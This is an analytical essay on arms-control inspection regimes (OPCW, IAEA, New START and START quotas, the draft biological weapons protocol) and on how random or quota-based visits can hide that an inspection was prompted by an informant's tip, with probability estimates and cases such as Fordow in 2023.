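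Even if the deception were a small wrong that could stop the production of nerve gas, the inspectorate would have to keep it secret for as long as it wanted states to trust its draws. If there were a 3% chance each year that somebody talked, the chance of exposure within 20 years would be 46%. Exposure would give governments that already disliked inspections a good reason to refuse them.

The deception would also provide poor cover. Inspectors visit fourth-category plants so rarely that a violator would strongly suspect a tip even if it believed the OPCW normally chose plants at random. The inspectorate would risk the credibility of all its draws to protect an informant whom the visit would probably expose anyway. If catching the violation were worth losing the informant, a challenge inspection could reach the plant without deception.

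## How do nuclear inspectors choose where to go without notice?

The IAEA visits many nuclear plants several times a year, while an average chemical plant in the OPCW's draw can wait decades for an inspection. The IAEA may make some of its visits without notice, and its planners may consider information from other governments. A tip about a nuclear plant should therefore be easier to hide than one about a chemical plant, provided that inspectors would have visited the nuclear plant anyway.

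### The rules on notice

Most states without nuclear weapons accept inspections under agreements based on a model the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 83 requires the IAEA to announce a routine inspection at least 24 hours ahead if the plant processes plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and usually a week ahead elsewhere. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched. The notice must name the inspectors, the plants and the dates.

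As an exception, paragraph 84 allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice, as a "supplementary measure" and "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The IAEA must still tell the state, whenever practicable, the general periods when it expects to inspect. The exception does not cover plants with very little nuclear material, which receive at most one routine inspection a year.

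The agreement doesn't define random sampling or require every day to be equally likely. A weighted draw therefore seems to fit the wording, but choosing a day because an informant named it does not. The IAEA could avoid the problem by giving the required notice, since an announced routine inspection doesn't have to be random. Paragraph 81 says the criteria for the timing and intensity of routine inspections "shall include" items such as the form of the material and the quality of the state's accounts, which leaves room for other criteria. The OPCW has no such choice for most chemical plants.

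The IAEA also has a larger allowance of inspections. For reactors and sealed stores, the model agreement allows one-sixth of an inspector's working year for each facility in the state. That comes to two working years for a state with 12 reactors, which the IAEA may divide unevenly among them. But paragraph 82 entitles the state to consultations if it thinks the inspection effort shows "undue concentration on particular facilities". A state could make that complaint if tips led the IAEA to visit one plant repeatedly.

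On routine inspections, inspectors may only visit "strategic points" agreed in advance and look at the plant's records. This limits how they can follow up on a tip, but because they take much the same route every time, it also gives some cover to a visit prompted by one.

Sokolski, in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, calls the inspections hardly "surprising" and cites the notice periods in paragraph 83, but he omits paragraph 84, which allows some inspections without notice. A government can still often anticipate an unannounced inspection, because it approves each inspector in advance and issues the visas, and its border officials may notice a team arriving from Vienna.

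Inspectors also need the host's cooperation to get through the gate quickly. In a guide for governments, IAEA (2014) explains that some national laws require an official to attend every inspection. Several states have changed their laws so that inspectors can start work without waiting for one. The IAEA and the plant agree on entry procedures and often rehearse them. On a real visit, inspectors may simply arrive at the gate and hand over the notification.

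### Random visits to enrichment plants

According to Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, centrifuge enrichment plants were the first to have a formal random inspection scheme. These plants pass uranium gas through cascades, groups of connected centrifuges in which each centrifuge enriches the gas slightly. By changing the connections, an operator could turn a plant that makes reactor fuel into one that makes material for weapons.

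In 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a negotiation among the nuclear inspectorates and countries with centrifuge technology, settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". Under this approach, inspectors visit the cascade hall at random, on average 4 to 12 times a year. The rate for each plant depends on how long its operator would need to modify the cascades and produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

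A simple model gives the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors make n visits a year, every day is equally likely, and a violation stays visible in the hall for d days. If inspectors always recognise what they see, the chance of detection is

D = 1 − (1 − n/365)^d.

| Visits a year | Violation visible for 30 days | Violation visible for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 63% | 95% |

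Random dates matter most for short violations. If inspectors came on the first of every month, they would never catch an operator who could reconnect the cascades, run them and restore them within 25 days. With twelve random visits a year, they would catch that operator 57% of the time.

It is less clear that random dates lead to faster detection. Sanborn and Lu describe a 1991 model by Canty and Avenhaus in which random dates do speed up detection, but that model assumes that the violator must choose a starting date before the year begins. They also describe a 1992 reply in which Sanborn let the violator wait and see when inspectors came, and random dates no longer led to faster detection. A violator who starts just after a visit has about 30 days until the next one under a fixed monthly schedule, and an average of 30 days under a random schedule with 12 visits a year.

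### Fuel plants, large sites and reactors

The IAEA relies on short-notice random inspections at plants that make reactor fuel. The operator declares, usually every day, the uranium that has arrived and the fuel that is ready to leave. It sends the declaration to a secure electronic mailbox, so it commits to the figures before knowing whether inspectors will come. The plant then keeps each item for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. The IAEA picks inspection dates at random and typically gives less than 24 or 48 hours' notice.

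In a 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant in the United States, inspectors made eight random visits in about six months. If the plant had kept every item for three working days, each would have had about an 18% chance of being there during an inspection:

1 − (1 − 8/125)³ = 0.18,

where 125 is the approximate number of working days in six months. An operator who falsified one item could expect to get away with it. One who falsified ten items at different times would face an 86% chance that inspectors arrived while at least one was still in the plant. In the actual trial, a small percentage of items moved on too quickly for inspectors to have any chance of checking them.

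Because the operator uses the mailbox to declare every item, inspectors can also examine one they have a tip about without giving away their interest by asking for its records first.

The IAEA's short-notice inspections at Japan's Tokai nuclear site are random in both time and place. Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues explain in *The site approach* that Japan and the IAEA divided the site into sectors, each holding one kind of material. Instruments measure most of the material that crosses between sectors. For the material that stays inside them, the IAEA planned an average of 30 to 36 inspections a year, each in a randomly chosen sector with about two hours' notice.

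If the site has six sectors and inspectors visit one each time, a given sector has about a 39% chance of an inspection in any month. Suppose a tip would certainly bring inspectors there that month. A host who saw a 10% chance of a tip would then raise that estimate to only 22% after a visit. At an average chemical plant in the OPCW's 2024 draw, the estimate would rise to 78%.

The IAEA has moved towards visiting ordinary power reactors less often. Under what it calls integrated safeguards, it may relax some checks on declared material once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. According to Sokolski, this cuts inspections of light-water reactors, the most common type, from four a year to one. Random inspections make up for part of the loss. At the sites of Japan's Joyo and Monju fast reactors, the agreed approach added random visits, with two hours'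 or two days' notice, to the annual inventory check.

Hiding intelligence is not a stated purpose of any of these schemes. Kikuchi and colleagues list the aims in the IAEA's 2002 guidelines for unannounced and short-notice inspections: to detect and deter violations, to check that cooperation with national authorities works, and to help inspectors use their rights to enter other buildings at short notice.

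### Random dates and random places

Random visits to a plant can hide the fact that inspectors came because of a tip about when something would happen there. Suppose an informant at an enrichment plant says that operators will reconnect a cascade next week. If inspectors normally make 12 random visits a year, there was already a 21% chance that they would come that week. Operators who thought there was a 10% chance that someone had tipped off the inspectors would raise that estimate to 35% after a visit. With only four random visits a year, they would raise it to 60%.

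A random choice among plants can hide a tip about where something is happening. Suppose a state has 20 similar reactors, the IAEA picks four at random each year for an extra inspection, and the state thinks there is a 10% chance that the IAEA has a tip about a particular reactor. A visit to that reactor would raise the state's estimate to 36%. If the tip also named the week and inspectors came then, the estimate would rise to 97%, because the chance of a random visit to that reactor in that week is only about 0.4%.

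The IAEA has found it easier to randomize the dates of inspections than the choice of plants. It traditionally treated all plants of one type alike, so that no state could complain of discrimination. According to Sanborn and Lu, consultants who met in 1991 endorsed the technical basis for random inspections but foresaw practical problems. The IAEA would have to keep its plans confidential, maintain inspectors' morale, and decide how to report on plants it did not select.

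Random inspections can also make thoroughness less suspicious. An inspectorate can meet the same detection target with frequent light checks or with fewer, more thorough ones at random times. For example, a check with a 60% chance of finding a violation, done in a randomly chosen half of the months, matches a monthly check with a 30% chance. The second plan halves the number of trips and makes long, thorough inspections normal, so inspectors with a tip can search thoroughly without standing out.

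### Asking to see other buildings

Routine inspections don't reach most of the places where a state might hide nuclear work. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, widens the agency's access. States that accept it must declare much more, including the use and contents of each building near their declared nuclear facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

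The IAEA doesn't need to suspect anything to visit a building inside a nuclear site. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* reproduces the rule that the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify what states declare, but may visit places "on a selective basis" to assure itself that there is no undeclared material. The IAEA can therefore choose a building for any relevant reason and does not have to choose at random.

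The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for an inspection or a check of the plant's design. In exceptional circumstances, it may give less than two hours. It must always state its reason in writing, but the reason can be very general. In an example from the 2014 guide, inspectors at a research reactor gave two hours' notice that they wanted to see waste buildings. Their stated purpose, to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, could apply to any building on any site.

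The choice of building may still suggest that inspectors are acting on intelligence. Suppose a site has 30 buildings and inspectors normally ask to see three. If the operator initially sees a 10% chance that they are acting on intelligence, going straight to the suspect building raises it to 53%. Inspectors can reduce this risk by waiting for an ordinary reason to ask. The guide warns operators to expect a request after they declare important changes to a site, so a new extension or a change of use would give the IAEA a good pretext.

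The IAEA needs a more specific reason to visit places away from nuclear sites, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory that studies enrichment without using nuclear material. It may visit only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. Article 4.d requires it to give the state a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The same conditions apply to taking environmental samples at a place the state has never declared.

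Questioning a state warns it of the IAEA's suspicions but need not expose their source. If an informant reports that a factory is making centrifuge parts, the IAEA might find an import record or a commercial satellite photograph that raises the same suspicion. It could then ask about that evidence without mentioning the informant.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers set a stricter rule for undeclared locations. Under Annex I, the IAEA had to give Iran the basis for its concerns and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access, but it had to give its reasons in writing and share relevant information. Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. If the two sides had not settled it within 14 days of the request, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to advise on what to do, and Iran then had three days to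 comply.

Iran could have had 24 days between learning the location and letting inspectors in, compared with about five for a chemical challenge inspection. The rule didn't require the IAEA to name an informant, but the details needed to persuade the commission might have been enough to identify one.

| Type of visit | Notice | What the IAEA must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced routine inspection | None | Nothing specific to the visit |
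| Short-notice random inspection | Usually under 24 or 48 hours | Nothing beyond the routine notice |
| Another building on a nuclear site | 24 hours, or 2 during an inspection | A written reason, which can be general |
| Declared location away from a nuclear site | 24 hours | The question or inconsistency, usually before asking for access |
| Undeclared location under the 2015 Iran deal | Up to 24 days in a dispute | The basis for its concerns, then written reasons |
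| Special inspection under INFCIRC/153 | Set after consultation | Why the information it has is inadequate |

The further inspectors go from the places they visit regularly, the more they have to explain. A tip about the cascade hall of a declared enrichment plant is the easiest to hide behind a routine or random inspection, while a tip about an unmarked warehouse is the hardest, because a random draw from declared sites could never select the warehouse.

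### Information from other governments

The IAEA openly accepts information from one state about another. Its glossary calls this "third party information" and includes material "collected through national means", a phrase broad enough to cover intelligence. For each state, a group of IAEA staff evaluates all the relevant information and prepares an annual plan of inspections and other checks. A tip can therefore influence the plan before anyone picks a date. The evaluation reports are internal, so the inspected state doesn't see how much weight the tip carried.

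In a paper on its "State-level concept", the IAEA (2014) described planning inspections around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. This gives the IAEA an official reason to treat similar plants in two countries differently. A government that receives more visits than its neighbour can't conclude that somebody informed on it, because the IAEA may have judged that the country's nuclear industry offers more ways to make a weapon.

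Russia led the objections to this approach, arguing that judging each state individually could make inspections subjective and political, and that intelligence from interested governments could be biased or false. Iran has long made similar complaints about Western intelligence. Italy had a similar worry about letting governments influence the OPCW draw, but such influence is harder for a state to check at the IAEA because no formula limits how much one government's information can count.

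The objections have some force, since a government could fabricate a tip to harass a rival, and the rival couldn't rebut evidence it never saw. But if the IAEA had to show its evidence to the suspected state, intelligence services would hold back whatever could expose a source. Refusing all such information would leave inspectors dependent on states' declarations and public sources. States have let the approach continue. According to a 2025 IAEA report, the agency's General Conference, in which all members have a vote, welcomed the clarifications in the 2014 paper.

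The IAEA has sometimes given up cover by revealing intelligence to win support for an inspection. In February 1993 it showed its Board of Governors American satellite photographs to back its request for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs helped persuade the Board, but they also showed North Korea what American satellites could see.

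### The Fordow inspection of January 2023

An unannounced inspection at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an inspection was random or prompted by a tip. The dates come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). In November 2022 inspectors confirmed that Iran was running two interconnected cascades, each of 166 advanced centrifuges, to enrich uranium up to 60%. That month the IAEA told Iran it intended to inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

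Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. Later that day, after they had finished, Iran changed the connections between the two cascades without telling the IAEA. At the next unannounced inspection, on 21 January, inspectors found that the connections differed substantially from those Iran had declared. The IAEA wrote to Iran on 23 January to say that it should have declared the change beforehand, and Iran supplied an updated description two days later.

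No public source shows whether inspectors returned on 21 January because of random selection or because of information they had received. The IAEA called the visit a routine inspection without advance notification, the kind that paragraph 84 links to random sampling. It did not say how it had chosen the date, and it did not mention a tip.

Inspectors had a good public reason to visit Fordow often, since Dawn reported that they were stepping up checks after Iran said it would dramatically expand enrichment there. If the chance of a visit on any given day was one in seven, inspectors would have arrived within five days of the change 54% of the time. At one in five, they would have done so 67% of the time. These daily rates are guesses, because the only public interval between visits is the one from 16 to 21 January.

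At either rate, the inspection is weak evidence of a tip. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that the IAEA knew about the change, and that if it knew, it would certainly have sent inspectors within five days. The inspection should have raised that estimate to 17% at most. If inspectors had been coming only 12 times a year, the estimate would have risen to 42%. The inspectors' work at the plant is no further evidence of a tip, since checking how the cascades are connected is an ordinary part of inspecting an enrichment plant.

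If there was a tip, the extra inspections hid it well. They worked much like the OPCW's twice-yearly inspections in Syria, but inspectors visited Fordow more often, so the timing of any one visit revealed less.

The timing also illustrates Sanborn's point about violators who wait. Iran made the change just after inspectors had left, when a fixed schedule would have given it the longest time before the next visit. The IAEA did not say whether Iran had chosen that timing deliberately. Frequent visits kept the delay to five days.

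### Access in Iran in late 2026

The IAEA can no longer make such visits to Fordow. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

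Inspectors returned to undamaged Iranian facilities for a time. By 19 November 2025, they had carried out more than a dozen inspections since returning, according to the United Nations' *IAEA / Grossi Board of Governors* (2025). IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* quotes the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, as saying that Iran had facilitated this access "with advance notice", so the inspections were not a surprise.

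The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

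The IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which it should check every month under its guidelines. It has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to go there on the day the strikes began, and the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location.

If Iran readmits inspectors, they can ask to see all the bombed plants without revealing a tip, because everyone knows why they want to go. Searching for the missing uranium without revealing a tip is harder. If the IAEA asked to see one particular tunnel that Iran had never declared, Iran would want to know who had pointed it out. The IAEA could hide the tip by asking to see a group of tunnels visible in commercial satellite photographs, but Iran would have to agree to many more visits.

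Iran is already watching for informants. It has complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed the need to keep the IAEA's work confidential. The reward may bring in tips, but it also makes them harder to hide, because officials who already expect informants will be quicker to suspect that a tip prompted a visit.

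## Can a right to inspect without giving reasons do the same job?

IAEA inspectors must give a reason, however general, when they ask to see another building on a nuclear site. Under a quota system, each side may make a fixed number of visits a year to sites on an agreed list, naming each site at short notice and without giving a reason. An inspectorate that wanted to hide a visit to a suspected plant among visits to plants nobody suspects would need this kind of right.

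The main example is New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It let each side make 18 inspections a year, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011). Ten were for bases with missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover each warhead but could not hide how many there were. Woolf calls these inspections "random", but the inspecting side chose both the site and the missile, so they were random only in the sense that the host could not predict them.

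Inspectors might choose a site because its declared numbers had changed, a new team needed practice, nobody had been there for a while, or they had a tip. Suppose American inspectors without a tip spread their 18 visits over 18 different facilities, and Russia had the 34 facilities that Woolf expected. Each facility would then have a 53% chance of a visit in a year. If a tip made a visit certain, the visit would be only 1.9 times as likely with a tip as without one, and it would raise a 10% suspicion of a tip to 17%. American inspectors could also be sure of reaching the site, without anyone having to pretend it had been chosen at random.

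START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, allowed 28 comparable visits a year when Russia had 60 facilities, so it gave intelligence-driven inspections about as much cover as New START. It also had a way to avoid revealing that the inspecting side has a source, which calling a site "suspect" would otherwise do. The two governments listed a few "suspect sites" in the treaty's database, and visits to them came out of the same annual quota of 15 as routine checks of declared data. Because both sides had agreed to the list in advance, a visit to one of these sites didn't show that the inspecting side had new information.

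### What a scarce visit reveals

The 17% figure assumes that every facility is equally likely to be visited. Inspectors who choose for themselves will visit some facilities more often than others, and the host can learn the pattern from past years. Another visit to a missile base they inspect nine years in ten reveals almost nothing, but a visit to a remote depot they have inspected once in ten years raises the host's suspicion to 53%. The host can calculate the odds in a random draw from the published rules, but it has to estimate how a rival uses a quota, perhaps by considering how it would use its own 18 visits.

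A quota is much worse at hiding a tip about a date. With 18 visits a year to 34 facilities, inspectors had about a 1% chance of visiting a given facility in a given week. If a tip brought them there that week, suspicion of a tip would rise to 92%. Even if the date looks ordinary, the choice of missile can raise suspicion. If a base has ten missiles and inspectors pick the one with an extra warhead, suspicion rises from 17% to 68%.

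Each choice of what to inspect reveals more when the quota is smaller. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a 1983 study by Baker, Hart and Doherty for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describes an early dispute over quotas. In talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted up to 20 inspections a year of unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, to check whether they were earthquakes or bombs. The Soviet Union would accept three. By January 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the two sides still disagreed about the number and how inspections would work. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and needed no inspections.

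Soviet negotiators had argued that a large quota would help spies, and that any inspection amounted to an official accusation. The second complaint applies more to a small quota than a large one. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and a tip would make an inspection certain. With 20 inspections a year, a visit would raise suspicion of a tip from 10% to 36%. With seven it would rise to 61%, and with three to 79%. A government with three visits can't spare one for a tremor it believes was an earthquake.

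It also matters whether unused visits expire. Baker and colleagues expected most visits to be routine if each side had to use its annual quota or lose it. If a government could save its visits, it might hold them until it received a tip, and the host would then have good reason to treat every visit as a sign that it had received one.

### How governments chose sites

Baker and colleagues proposed that a committee from several US agencies draw up a yearly schedule that spread routine visits over Soviet missile sites by random sampling. Officials could add a visit when satellites or other sources detected something suspicious at a site, but only with approval from a higher level. Baker and colleagues expected these intelligence-driven visits to be fewer than the routine ones, but thought them more important.

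This is close to the mixture that cover requires, but they did not list hiding intelligence-driven visits among their reasons for recommending it. They wanted routine visits to check Soviet data, train inspectors, deter cheating and get both governments used to inspections. Censors removed parts of the study before its release, including some of a section on intelligence, so the original may have included more about using routine visits as cover.

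They also warned that the Soviet Union might stage suspicious activity, either to waste an American visit or to find out what American intelligence could see. For example, Soviet troops could move a dummy missile where only one type of satellite would notice it. If inspectors arrived that week, when the chance of an ordinary visit was only 1%, Soviet commanders would learn something about what the satellite could detect. Inspectors could keep that secret by waiting a few months, but a real missile might be gone by then.

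The study is a plan written four years before the treaty it was meant for, so it can't show how governments later used their quotas. Woolf gives some evidence about practice, reporting that START inspections were meant to confirm what each side had learned from satellites and other national intelligence systems or from exchanges of data. Intelligence therefore influenced what inspectors checked, but this does not establish that a secret tip decided the choice of any particular site. The ordinary need to check declared numbers could account for many of the visits.

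Deterrence was the usual public argument for the quota. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the negotiations, told senators that both sides would know that inspectors could uncover discrepancies. Woolf, more cautiously, says that ten inspections a year could not establish the total number of warheads but had some chance of catching an overloaded missile. If one missile in 20 carried extra warheads and inspectors picked ten missiles at random, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

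### What became of the quota treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then ten, until the inspections ended in 2001. Once the missiles were gone, inspectors mostly checked that old bases and depots stayed free of them. A tip about a hidden missile would probably have concerned a place these inspections did not cover. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

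The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons of NATO members and of the Soviet Union and its allies. Each state had to accept a quota of inspections, which in the treaty's later years equaled 15% of the number of its declared units and depots. At that rate, a visit prompted by a tip would raise suspicion to 43%. The inspectors' nationality could also be a clue, because many governments shared the right to inspect. If a country that seldom sent inspectors suddenly did so, the host might wonder what that country's spies had found. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it.

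New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted that the expiry left the two countries without a bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). None of the three treaties now gives anyone a working right to inspect.

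### Random visits in the draft biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. Between 1995 and 2001, about 55 states negotiated a protocol that would have created one. The draft relied on "randomly-selected transparency visits" rather than letting governments choose sites. The visits would have been to declared facilities, such as vaccine plants and laboratories that work on defences against germ weapons.

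Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, set out how the final draft would have worked. The new organisation could make up to 120 visits of all kinds a year, of which 60 to 90 would be random. A country's chance of a visit would be proportional to the number of facilities it had declared, within three limits:

- No country would receive more than seven random visits a year.
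- Every country with declared facilities would receive at least two in any five years.
- No facility would receive more than three in any five years.

If states had declared 500 facilities, 60 to 90 visits a year would have given the average facility a 12% to 18% chance of being visited. If a tip had guaranteed a visit, that visit would have raised suspicion to between 38% and 48%. A country with 100 facilities would have had worse cover, because the cap of seven visits would have raised suspicion to at least 61%.

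The limits would also have made some visits predictable. A facility that had received three visits in two years would have known that it would receive no more for the next three years. A country with a single facility and no visits for three years would have known that two visits were due in the next two years. Pearson (1999) reports in *Visits* that an earlier draft contained a clause to rule out such predictions, but states had not yet agreed on it.

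Supporters thought random visits would cause less offence than targeted ones. A targeted visit would follow from something odd in a declaration, so its host would know that somebody had doubts. Pearson described random visits as "non-accusatory and non-confrontational", with no question of whether the facility was breaking the rules. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson 1997) recounts that, earlier in the talks, the European Union had argued that the organisation should start visits objectively to keep them from becoming confrontational, and had wanted a quota to limit the burden on industry.

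States disagreed about which facilities should go into the draw. Non-aligned and other countries suggested including only defence laboratories and laboratories with the highest level of containment. Pearson counted about 90 of these in states' 1997 reports, 68 of them in Western countries. Under that proposal, the draw would have given no cover for a visit to a vaccine factory.

A government with a tip had few other ways to get inspectors into a suspect facility. Suspicion did not raise a facility's chance of being selected in the random draw. A facility investigation needed approval from a majority of the organisation's executive council, whereas a chemical weapons challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it. The most discreet option was probably to find a real inconsistency in the facility's declaration and ask about it, which could lead to a clarification visit.

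On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley objected to its "twice-removed randomness". The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. States would declare an almost arbitrary selection of their facilities, and inspectors would then visit a random sample of the declared sites. He argued that most visits would go to the countries least likely to be making weapons, and that even innocent hosts would risk exposing trade secrets or work on defences.

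Mahley was right that random visits to declared facilities would rarely find a secret programme. If the United States had 10,000 relevant facilities, seven visits a year would reach fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Pearson claimed only that a violator would be very unlikely to risk using a declared site that might receive a visit. Keeping violators out of well-equipped factories could slow them down, but it would also push their work into places where random selection gives inspectors neither access nor cover.

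*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that statements on behalf of more than 50 negotiating states had supported the draft that week. The talks still collapsed, and the group could not even agree on a final report. The draft might have failed even without the American rejection. Mahley quoted other delegations that wanted to delete the draft's references to trade secrets and to abolish separate export controls. A United Nations transcript shows that a working group on strengthening the convention was still redrafting its own report in August 2026.

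### Two rivals or many members?

The table compares the cover under each system for a visit that a tip had made certain, starting from a suspicion of 10%.

| System | Visits a year | Sites on the list | Suspicion after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START quota | 18 | 34 | 17% |
| START quota | 28 | 60 | 19% |
| European conventional forces quota | 15% of sites | Varied by country | 43% |
| Draft biological protocol's draw | 60 to 90 | 500 (assumed) | 38% to 48% |
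| OPCW draw in 2024 | 137 | 4,441 | 78% |

The nuclear quotas offer the best cover mainly because their lists are short. To match New START, the OPCW would have to inspect about 2,350 plants a year. The right to withhold reasons matters more for detection, because it lets inspectors go straight to a listed site when they have a tip, which they could not have arranged under either of the two draws. Inspectors also get more from each visit under a quota, since they can check declared data at the site they have secretly come to see.

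Quotas suit two rivals with similar forces. In UNIDIR's *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999), Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, pointed out that under such treaties each party is both inspector and inspected. A government that harasses its rival's inspectors can expect the same treatment, as Baker and colleagues noted. A government can also act on a tip without passing it through an international office, where it might leak. But the host knows that the inspectors work for a government with spies and satellites, and may suspect a tip before they arrive. If the host puts the chance of a tip at 50% beforehand, a New START visit raises its estimate to 65%.

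Quotas are easier to abuse in a body with many members. Suppose each of the OPCW's 193 members could choose one plant a year without giving a reason. A group of allies could send all their visits to one rival. If a cap limited visits to that rival, its friends could use them up by choosing clean plants. Under the OPCW's present cap, eight friendly governments could use up a whole year's visits to a state with 100 plants in January. Members without intelligence services would have little to guide their choice and might lend their visits to a stronger ally.

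A random draw prevents this and fits ElBaradei's condition that an international inspectorate treat all members without discrimination. It is the better choice for a large membership, even though it cannot respond to a tip. The OPCW could get some of the benefit of a quota by letting its Director-General choose one visit in ten without giving reasons. Inspectors could then be sure of reaching plant 37, but with so many plants on the list, their arrival would still raise suspicion of a tip to nearly 80%.

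## Has mixing tips with random checks worked elsewhere?

Arms inspectorates appear never to have tested whether a host can tell an intelligence-driven visit from an ordinary one. The available evidence comes from workplaces, airports, a war and a tax office, where people have mixed secret information with chance or routine.

### Will informants speak if false reports protect them?

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model predicts that frightened informants will speak if noise weakens the link between a report and its consequences. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, tested this idea in laboratory experiments that compared direct questions with two ways of adding noise. In Warner's randomized response, a die or spinner sometimes tells respondents what to answer, and in "hard garbling", the survey system changes some answers at random.

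In theory, randomized response should work no better than a direct question, because respondents can choose whether to follow the die. Anyone afraid of retaliation can say no even when the die tells them to say yes. If everyone does this, a yes can come only from somebody who means it, and the protection disappears. Hard garbling avoids the problem because respondents can't prevent the randomization.

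Hard garbling produced more information than direct questions in the laboratory. But randomized response worked much better than the theory predicted, and false accusations slightly biased the estimates of how much each method helped. When participants could learn from other people's experience, their behaviour moved closer to the predictions. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations could not rely on randomized response for regular use.

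An inspectorate faces a similar problem if it leaves cover visits to its inspectors' discretion. Busy inspectors may skip visits to plants that nobody suspects, leaving mostly visits prompted by tips.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested hard garbling in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Outside working hours, interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half the workers, chosen at random, answered direct questions. For the others, the system recorded every yes as a yes but also changed two in every ten noes to yeses, which interviewers explained beforehand.

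| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. The increases don't include the false yeses, which the researchers removed with the formula

estimated share = (recorded share of yeses − 0.2) / 0.8.

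If 26% of the recorded answers were yes, for example, the estimate would be 7.5%.

Most workers seem to have understood the scheme, since only 8.8% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted those workers as answering no, garbling still raised reports of each type of harassment by 3.6 to 3.8 points. Everybody also answered a direct question about whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbling group was no more likely to say yes, which suggests that its members did not simply trust the survey as a whole more.

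It is less clear whether respondents were reacting to the garbling itself. The explanation also told them the system was safe, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance may have been what mattered. They suggest repeating the experiment with the same script but only one automatic yes in 100. If that worked too, the amount of garbling would matter less than the promise of protection. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, the registration for a follow-up trial, includes a comparison of different garbling rates.

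A guilty supervisor knows which workers he has harassed, just as the managers of plant 37 know what they are hiding. But supervisors never saw the individual answers, and senior managers received only aggregated results. The experiment therefore shows that victims will report more when someone promises them cover, but it can't show whether that cover would deceive a supervisor trying to work out who had reported him.

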